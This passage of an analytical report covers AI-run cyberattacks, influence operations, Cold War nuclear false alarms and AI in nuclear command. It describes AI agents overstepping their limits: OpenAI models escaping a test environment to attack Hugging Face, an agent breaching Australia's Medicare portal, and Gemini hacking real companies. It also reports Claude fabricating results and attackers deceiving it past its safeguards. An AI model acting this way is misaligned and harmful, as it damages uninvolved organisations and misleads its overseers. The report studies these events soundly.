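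The same reports listed more than 100 tactics, many of them meant to silence critics rather than persuade an audience. The operators said they had spread a fake obituary of one dissident living abroad. They also said they had provoked another into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X did restrict his account, though OpenAI could not confirm why. A campaign like this can succeed if one person stops posting, and neither view counts nor the Breakout Scale would capture that effect.

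Companies also cannot measure how years of fakes affect public trust, including any growth in the liar's dividend. Reports about propaganda may add to the damage. Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets, and that one of them flooded fact-checkers with requests to debunk its fakes. They also cite research in which alarm about disinformation lowered trust in the media and made people more sceptical of accurate news. A fake that few people saw at first can therefore still do some harm when news reports about it reach millions.

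## Reports of cyber attacks run with AI

Tests show that AI agents can break into simulated networks that nobody is guarding. Evidence about real attacks comes from AI companies that catch their own users carrying them out, security firms that investigate break-ins, government agencies and sometimes victims. Between November 2025 and November 2026, these sources described attacks in which people did less and less of the work. Most of the attackers were stealing information, and none of these cases caused destruction like NotPetya's.

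### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

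People chose the targets, and Claude then explored the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and sorted the stolen data. A person had to approve the move from exploring to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This figure doesn't measure how much AI added to the attackers' abilities, since older hacking programs also do most of the repetitive work. The working times are more informative. If an operator needs ten minutes to review four hours of Claude's work, one person could in principle supervise 24 such tasks at once. The real number would be lower because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude sometimes made things up, for example by reporting passwords that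 did not work or presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some experts doubted the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Other security researchers complained that Anthropic left out technical details, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, that would help defenders look for the group in their own networks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the people behind such studies of scaring the public so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

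Anthropic's report partly answers Tentler, because it explains that the operators lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic also corrected the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second, the figure in an early version, to a few per second. But the report still lacks the technical details the researchers wanted. It names no victims and does not explain how Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese government.

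LeCun's suspicion is harder to assess. Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful, and in the report it advises security teams to use AI for defence. But it also describes how attackers got past its safeguards and how Claude invented results, which would be unusual in an advertisement.

### Spies, thieves and an activist in 2026

Anthropic gave more evidence in its September 2026 report on misuse, which lists addresses and websites that several of the attackers used. Part of one case also matches a report that Microsoft published in July.

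That case involves a Russian-speaking group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. The group only planned attacks on some of them or scouted them from outside, but it took email from at least eight and stole software for a drone's vision system. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage.

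People chose each target and adjusted the agents' instructions, while AI ran much of the operation, from finding targets to organising the stolen data. The agents also checked whether security products could detect the group's malicious software, and rebuilt it if it was detected. Attackers previously had to do this work themselves, so each detection slowed them down.

Some of the victims had no connection to the war in Ukraine. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi to reach people of interest, and this exposed other guests too. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

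Criminals used agents in much the same way. Anthropic found several groups that it suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One group broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies' separate areas in shared cloud services. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. An access token keeps someone logged in, so a thief with a valid one can often get in without a password.

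A program can copy a whole store of tokens at once, so the speed is less remarkable than it sounds. The number of victims depends mostly on how many companies relied on the same supplier, as it did when NotPetya spread through Ukrainian tax software.

In another case, a French-speaking activist who apparently worked alone attacked 42 organisations, including political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records of people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine on the dark web that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

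Anthropic thinks that campaigns like these would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier. This is its strongest claim that AI made attackers more capable, but it rests on the investigators' judgement, since nobody can observe what the same activist would have done without Claude. Anthropic adds that the attacks used familiar techniques. It also says that how autonomously the AI acts does not determine how much harm an attack does, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step.

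### Google's report of an unattended attack

Google's reports show a similar progression. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* covers a later case in which someone broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents there. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems on their own.

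In November, Google reported that hackers had carried out what it believes is the first attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system of several AI agents that watched for new fixes to widely used software. When a fix appeared, the system worked out which flaw it repaired, wrote an exploit and used it. Data on the hackers' server suggested they were targeting French websites in media, entertainment and education.

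People still built the system and started it, and its settings file contained instructions for a human user. But they made their decisions before the attack, not during it. This makes spillovers more likely, because nobody looks at each victim and decides whether to continue.

| Attack | What people did | What AI did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Chose targets and approved important steps | 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
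| Russian-speaking spies, 2026 | Chose each target and adjusted instructions | Ran much of the operation | Email stolen from at least eight organisations |
| Theft of access tokens, 2026 | Set the goals and handled extortion | Nearly all the work of the theft | Over 2,100 sets of tokens from more than 40 tenants |
| Unattended attack, 2026 | Built and started the system | Every stage of the intrusion | French websites among the apparent targets |

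Whether Google's case was the first depends on the definition, because Anthropic had already described criminal operations that ran for hours or days with little supervision.

The unattended system was fast, but it left plenty of traces for investigators. That matters more to a spy who wants to stay hidden for a long time than to a thief who leaves quickly. Much of what attackers get from AI may also be useless. For example, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

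Google has a commercial interest in such findings too. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which Google published on the same day as the report, promoted the company's AI defence product as an answer to autonomous attacks.

### Counts of exploited zero-days

If AI is helping attackers find new flaws, the number of exploited zero-days should rise. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025.

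August could have been an unusual month. Zero-days are not independent events, because attackers often combine several flaws in one attack. With an average of 11 zero-days a month, the chance of 22 or more in a given month would be about 0.2 percent if they were independent and 2.5 percent if they always came in pairs. If they came in pairs, the chance of at least one such month in eight would be about 19 percent.

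The longer record is better evidence of a real increase. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. If attackers exploited 11 a month from January to July 2026, the total by the end of August was about 99, nearly as many as in all of 2023.

However, Google can count only the zero-days that somebody notices. Suppose attackers exploit 44 every month. If defenders go from noticing a quarter of them to half, the count rises from 11 to 22 even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. Defenders have also been using better AI, so they have probably become better at noticing attacks. The count also includes flaws that people found and exploited without AI.

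Google's researchers attributed the increase in attacks mainly to rapid exploitation of flaws that were already public, "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (Greig 2026, *Google*). Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. In one case, a security company's AI agent found a flaw in remote-access software. Attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups joined them within a week.

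### Attacks in Switzerland

Governments, which unlike Anthropic and Google have no AI products to sell, have also begun to confirm attacks by AI agents. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced its first cases on 24 November 2026 in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Two days later, its director, Florian Schütz, said there had been five attacks, four of them successful.

According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), three of the five attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications suppliers. Two of these three attacks succeeded, but neither caused major disruption. The agency has not named the victims, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

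Four successes in five attempts may overstate how often agents succeed, because the small and medium-sized companies among the victims came forward voluntarily, and similar companies whose defences stopped an agent may not have noticed the attempt or bothered to report it. The agency also changed its account, having said in its first notice that every known attack had succeeded.

Other governments describe similar attacks. Italy's incident response team saw agents break into large numbers of systems within a few hours. The British agency said some recent AI-assisted attacks had disabled online services, while others had given attackers access they could use later. Schütz stressed that agents still depend on existing weaknesses. *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Schütz's agency wants organisations to install critical fixes within 24 hours.

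### Break-ins that nobody intended

AI companies have also caused break-ins by accident while testing or using their own agents. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by AI agents, which spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets.

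Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. The company reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible or which model the agents used.

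Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible for the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that the company was testing how well the models could exploit software when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

News reports called the agent "rogue", but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), disagreed because he thought it had done what OpenAI asked, though by cheating. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. Both points are reasonable, though neither makes much difference to a victim. The case is also one of the best documented, because the victim described the attack before it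 knew the cause, and the company responsible then admitted it.

The spillover was clearer in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

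OpenAI had found the incident by 12 August, in a review of billions of test and training runs. It first told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said much the same, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. The harm seems to have been small, but Australians had no say in how a company in California tested or supervised its agents.

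Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test by the firm Irregular. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) attributes this to human error. The test involved a fictional company whose name matched a real internet domain, and some of the test environments had internet access by mistake. Gemini stopped when it identified the systems as belonging to real companies, and Google said Gemini had done no damage. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a similar incident that summer.

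### Espionage and crime compared with sabotage

Spies and thieves ran most of the deliberate attacks, and AI agents are useful to both. Agents can try many targets at once, and the attacker usually loses little when an attempt fails. They can also search through far more stolen data than a person could read.

Sabotage is often harder. To damage a power station, for example, an attacker may have to understand equipment that few other sites use, without being able to practise on it. An AI agent that makes things up is also a bigger problem when a mistake could reveal the attack before it does any damage.

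Among Anthropic's cases, the closest to sabotage was a criminal group's break-in at an energy company. The group said it could remotely control the current in customers' home electric-car chargers. If so, it could have switched many chargers on or off at once, which might strain a local grid. But extortionists have reasons to exaggerate, and Anthropic did not report that anyone had interfered with the chargers.

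The lack of known AI-run sabotage is only weak evidence that nobody is preparing it, because intruders preparing sabotage look like spies until they do damage. The two successful attacks on Swiss infrastructure could have been espionage, crime or preparation for sabotage.

### Attribution and deterrence

Anthropic says that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because spies, criminals and a lone activist now run similar campaigns. Investigators used to suspect a state when an intruder exploited several zero-days and worked in dozens of networks at once, because few others could afford the staff.

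Suppose a country suffers ten highly skilled cyber attacks a year, nine by foreign states and one by criminals. An investigator who blames a foreign state for every attack will be right 90 percent of the time. If AI then lets criminals carry out 21 such attacks a year while states still carry out nine, the investigator will be right only 30 percent of the time.

One of Anthropic's cases shows that the skill of an attack can be a misleading guide to who is behind it. A Chinese-speaking group had AI agents searching for flaws around the clock, and in one month the agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations, including foreign government agencies. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not say that the Chinese government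 directed it.

AI also weakens other clues to who carried out an attack. Investigators often connect attacks by finding the same malicious software in each, but AI agents can keep rewriting it. Several of the attackers used stolen AI accounts, so their activity appeared to come from the accounts' owners. The evidence in Google's unattended case was mostly Russian-language comments in the code. Like the Burke Institute's translation slip, these comments point to a language but don't identify a government.

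Attackers' actions still give some clues about whether they are spies or criminals. Stealing email from foreign embassies suggests spying, and running a shop for stolen payment cards suggests crime. AI companies can also see what attackers type, which is probably how Anthropic learned about the student's job applications. They can't see this when attackers run open-weight models on their own computers.

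Governments still attribute many attacks to states. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the head of Britain's NCSC says the agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about 75 percent were linked to states. These figures predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the agency has seen since September.

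Poor attribution weakens deterrence by punishment. Let q be the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, P the cost of the punishment to the attacker and G what the attacker gains. The threat deters a calculating attacker only if:

q × P > G

If an attack is worth $10 million to the attacker and the punishment would cost it $40 million, the chance of punishment, q, has to be above 25 percent to deter the attack. If AI reduces q from 40 to 20 percent, the expected punishment falls from $16 million to $8 million, and the attack becomes worthwhile. The victim could threaten a punishment twice as large, but would do twice as much harm if it blamed the wrong country.

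Punishment also has to suit the attacker. Sanctions or military threats might restrain a government, but they would have done little to deter the activist who attacked European political parties or a gang in a country that does not arrest its hackers. A government can instead make attacks less likely to succeed, for example by installing security fixes quickly. This reduces G whoever the attacker is, so the government does not need to identify them.

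Accidental attacks are a different problem because there may be no hostile actor to deter. If Australian officials had discovered the Medicare breach in June, they would have seen an intruder searching government health systems and might have suspected a foreign intelligence service. A wrong guess about who broke into a statistics portal could cause a diplomatic quarrel, and the same mistake about a nuclear command system could be far more dangerous.

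## The record of nuclear warning and command systems

Several times during the Cold War, computerized warning systems showed American and Soviet officers nuclear attacks that were not happening. These systems followed fixed rules and did not use modern AI, but someone still had to decide within minutes whether to trust them. Officers who rely on AI would face the same problem.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

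On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. The same data appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Software simulating an attack had passed from a test into the live warning system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

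Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, described a false alarm that reached President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. At three in the morning, a military aide, William Odom, phoned Brzezinski to say that about 250 missiles were coming. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he waited for confirmation. Odom called back and raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Archive places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980.

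The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger." Journalists later asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one. An official did not rule this out, and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

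Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June. At 2:25 a.m., a screen at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. By 2:27, SAC had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported a minute later that no sensor had detected anything, and SAC's screen cleared, but at 2:31 it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Soon afterwards a screen at the Pentagon showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

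NORAD judged the data false at 2:40. Even so, nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Strategic Air Command ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first signal.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, found that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The report concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war.

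Podvig is less reassured, because the officers could see data directly from some of the sensors and still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. Their checklists had no option for distrusting it. On 6 June the false numbers returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not have settled whether the warning was real if NORAD's own staff did not know how the software had reached its conclusion.

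Nobody took an irreversible step in 1980, but the chip's errors were easy to recognise. The 1979 alarm was more dangerous in this respect because its data came from a simulation designed to look like a real attack.

NORAD's repairs were simple. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD built a separate $16 million test centre, changed the format of the line-check messages, and added software to check that outgoing warnings matched the data behind them. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

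### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a centre near Moscow that checked warnings from Oko, a new network of Soviet satellites. His screens showed a missile launch from an American base in Montana, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds had reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensor. The sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up this way near the equinox. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the Soviet Union had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

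Petrov had about ten minutes to decide whether the alarm was real. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001) says that he judged it false in less than five, and that the General Staff had already received the alarm automatically. He thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the system had flaws.

Russia Matters adds that Soviet radars showed no attack. But missiles took about 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning. They would have shown nothing in the first five minutes even if the attack had been real, so Petrov's other reasons were better.

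Petrov's judgement was right, but he may not have prevented a war. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) explains that a validated alarm would have led to a conference call between the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to send a launch order. Even then, the normal procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation.

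Soviet leaders could wait because they expected enough weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

In the autumn of 1979, Odom, the aide who phoned Brzezinski, argued against a new option in American war plans to launch missiles while an attack was still under way. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit empty silos.

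Waiting for explosions before retaliating protects against false alarms of any cause, but a state can wait only if it trusts its second-strike capability. Better tracking of missile trucks could weaken that trust and so make false alarms more dangerous. Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launch on warning since 2020. Podvig thinks Russia may have added this to keep opponents uncertain, and that its basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

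### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. Their backup was Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. It can launch missiles that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Western writers often call the system the Dead Hand and describe it as automatic. According to Podvig, the preliminary command would authorise a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post. A false warning of incoming missiles would not meet these conditions.

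In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed automating the reserve post's decision during a crisis and telling the United States when they had done so. This would have been a real version of the automated threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested on the British public. The idea did not win enough support, and Podvig says the system never operated this way.

Under Perimeter, officers in a bunker would have made the final decision. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, called them a "human firewall" in ABC News's *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, though experts disagree about whether they would have hesitated or followed orders. Hoffman said Perimeter's purpose was to take pressure off ageing leaders. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

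Perimeter could therefore make a hasty launch less likely but also create a new way for a launch to happen by mistake. RAND has modelled three routes to an unintended nuclear war, including one in which Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, falsely indicates an attack.

*Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. It also mentions unconfirmed claims that Perimeter's central software uses AI. In a system designed in the 1980s, "AI" could mean little more than a list of fixed rules.

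### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

As in the search for missile trucks, even a very accurate sensor gives mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99.9 percent of attacks but also gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over 10 million days there would be about 100 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean a real attack only about 9 percent of the time. As a formula, with p for the daily chance of attack, d for the detection rate and f for the daily chance of a false alarm, this is:

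p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

A second sensor of the same quality, with completely independent errors, would repeat only 1 in 10,000 of the first sensor's false alarms, or an average of 0.1 in 10 million days. If only alarms from both sensors counted, 99.9 percent of those alarms would be real, but the pair would miss about 0.2 percent of attacks instead of 0.1 percent.

This gain depends on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. If 10 percent of false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, the sensors will share about 100 false alarms in 10 million days, which equals the number of attacks.

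| Warning system | Chance that an alarm means a real attack |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 9% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 50% |
| Two fully independent sensors | 99.9% |
| Two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms | 91% |
| Two sensors that share 10% of their false alarms | 50% |
| Two sensors that share all their false alarms | 9% |

Under these assumptions, adding an independent sensor helps far more than using AI to remove 90% of one sensor's false alarms. AI could also make sensors less independent. If the same model interprets both satellite and radar data, or developers train two models on the same simulated attacks, both sensors may produce the same false alarm.

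American warning systems in 1980 used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars to track the missile itself. But data from both went into NORAD's messages, so one faulty chip could corrupt them. The officers could recognise the error partly because SAC and the Pentagon also had displays that received some data directly from the sensors. An AI system that combined all the data into one assessment and replaced those displays would remove this check.

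The real rate of false alarms was much higher than in this example. Hart and Goldwater found that between January 1979 and June 1980 there were 3,703 routine conferences about sensor signals or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four cases led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the final kind of conference, which would have included the president. If those four count as false alarms, there was one every 137 days. With the same daily chance of attack as in the example, about one in 730 such alarms would be real.

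The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. In a crisis where the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the single sensor in the example would be real 91 percent of the time. Officers who could safely dismiss an alarm on a quiet day might have good reason to believe an identical one during a war scare, though it could still be false.

### Present uses of AI in nuclear command

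In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that the Pentagon was mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, other military operations and office work, with nuclear operations "clearly taking a back seat." The only use they mention in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is cybersecurity.

The United States is also working on AI for missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither development project is evidence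 that AI already judges nuclear warnings.

Public evidence about Russia mostly concerns older kinds of automation. Ryabikhin describes a new command system, due to be introduced after 2016, that could send orders directly to missile launchers. He also says that Oko's designers removed a visual channel through which an operator could help evaluate warnings. They argued that highly trained experts had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be affected by emotion. Petrov's case counts against that decision, because he rejected a false alarm that the algorithm had accepted.

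There is little reliable public information about AI in the nuclear command systems of China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. China agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not rule out many other uses of AI. According to Ryabikhin, only Russia and the United States had full-scale missile warning systems in 2019, so the other states had less warning data for AI to process.

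AI can also affect nuclear decisions from outside the command system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* gives intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as examples. It argues that human control may mean little if leaders depend on assessments written by AI, or if AI speeds up events so much that leaders have to depend on them.

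The risk depends heavily on whether somebody could still catch a mistake.

| Use of AI | Possible mistake | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance: predicting which parts will fail | A radio link breaks without warning | Technicians |
| Cybersecurity: blocking intruders | The software cuts off a real command post | Operators using another link |
| Sensor processing: telling missiles from other objects | A false alarm or a missed attack | Officers with independent sensors |
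| Decision support: summarising threats and options | A summary leaves out a reason for doubt | Leaders and advisers, if they can see the original evidence |
| Launch: sending the order without a person | A nuclear attack by mistake | Nobody |

An AI use listed near the top of this table can still disrupt the functions listed lower down. The 1979 alarm came from a software test, and the 1980 alarms came from messages that checked the telephone lines. An AI maintenance tool that only reads records is much safer than one that can write to the live warning system.

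Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that worry most about their second-strike capability to accept the riskiest automation. They add that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people controlled them.

### Whether AI would reduce false alarms

The case for AI starts from the amount of satellite and radar data, which analysts may be unable to review in a few minutes. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier ones, or spot unusual readings from a faulty sensor. If these checks took one minute instead of four, a leader would have three more minutes to think, or to wait for radar to confirm what a satellite had detected.

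AI would have helped more with some Cold War alarms than with others. It could easily have detected that the numbers of 3 June 1980 made no sense, but the officers noticed this too, and NORAD prevented a repeat with ordinary software. Most of the 33 minutes passed after NORAD had first reported that its sensors showed nothing, so faster analysis would have saved little time, and better procedures would have saved more.

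AI might do better with the sunlight reflections that caused the 1983 false alarm. Forden and colleagues note that Russia later collected many years of data on such natural phenomena, which a model could learn from. But the data from Oko's first months might not have included an example of the sun, clouds and satellite in that position. The Soviet Union's remedy included another satellite that watched the American missile fields from a different angle, which made the sensors more independent.

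The 1979 alarm would have been the hardest for AI to recognize as false. There has never been a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train a model on simulated ones. The false data in 1979 was itself a simulated attack, and a model trained on similar simulations could have been very confident that it was real.

Developers have plenty of data on missile tests, space launches and false alarms, so they can realistically train software to recognise a launch. Training it to recognise the start of a nuclear war is much harder, because that depends on what the other government intends as well as on what the sensors detect. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a missile from understanding the political and military situation.

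Rare events also make such software hard to test. To be 95 percent confident that false alarms happen on no more than 1 day in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They could run the software on recorded data instead, but few sensors have 82 years of records. To confirm a detection rate of at least 99.9 percent with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 real attacks without a miss. Simulations can supply enough test cases, but they include only the kinds of attack and error that somebody thought of.

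This objection is weaker against software that advises officers to doubt an alarm than against software that advises them to believe one. If AI classifies a real warning as false, a state that plans to retaliate only after an attack loses little, because it was going to wait anyway, but a state that plans to launch on warning could lose the missiles it hoped to save.

### The Minab school strike

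There is no modern case of AI contributing to a nuclear false alarm, but a conventional attack offers a limited comparison. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Agahi reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The American military was using AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made choosing targets much faster.

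The software's role in this strike is disputed. Agahi cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. But the military's use of AI to find targets in the war does not prove that software picked out the school, or that people would have avoided the mistake without it.

Choosing a target also differs from judging a warning. The attackers in Minab decided when to strike and could have taken longer to check, whereas an officer who sees incoming missiles on a screen cannot delay them. But if the mistake came from faulty intelligence, a second AI system using the same records would probably have approved the same target. Catching the mistake would have required a separate source, such as a recent photograph of the playground.

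## False information and hacking in crises between nuclear-armed states

The false alarms of the Cold War came from technical faults and natural accidents, but in a modern crisis someone could fake signs of an attack. A forged video might make a government expect a strike, and finding an intruder in its military networks might seem to confirm the fear. Propaganda, hacking and doubts about nuclear deterrence would then make each other more dangerous. The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best recent evidence of how much of this happens in practice.

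### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and suggested that India had staged the attack. The two countries fought from 7 to 10 May, and fewer than 200 people seem to have died. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) calls the fighting their most severe military confrontation since the 1971 war.

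The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs the fighting from official statements, news reports, debris and satellite images. The table compares its account with some of the false or unsupported claims made during the same days. Many of these examples come from *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) by ISD, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation.

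| Date | Military events | False or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | India hits nine sites that it links to terrorists, and Pakistan probably shoots down several Indian aircraft | A picture of Gaza in 2021 shows a Pakistani city "burning" |
| 8 May | Pakistan sends drones overnight, and India attacks air defence radars | Pakistan denies sending drones, a deepfake shows its spokesman admitting losses, and posts say Karachi's port is destroyed |
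| 9 May | Both sides launch more drones | The port's own account reports heavy damage |
| 10 May | India strikes at least 11 military sites, Pakistan fires ballistic missiles, and the two agree to a ceasefire | Pakistan says that six Indian missiles fell on India, and posts say hackers have shut down 70 percent of India's power grid |

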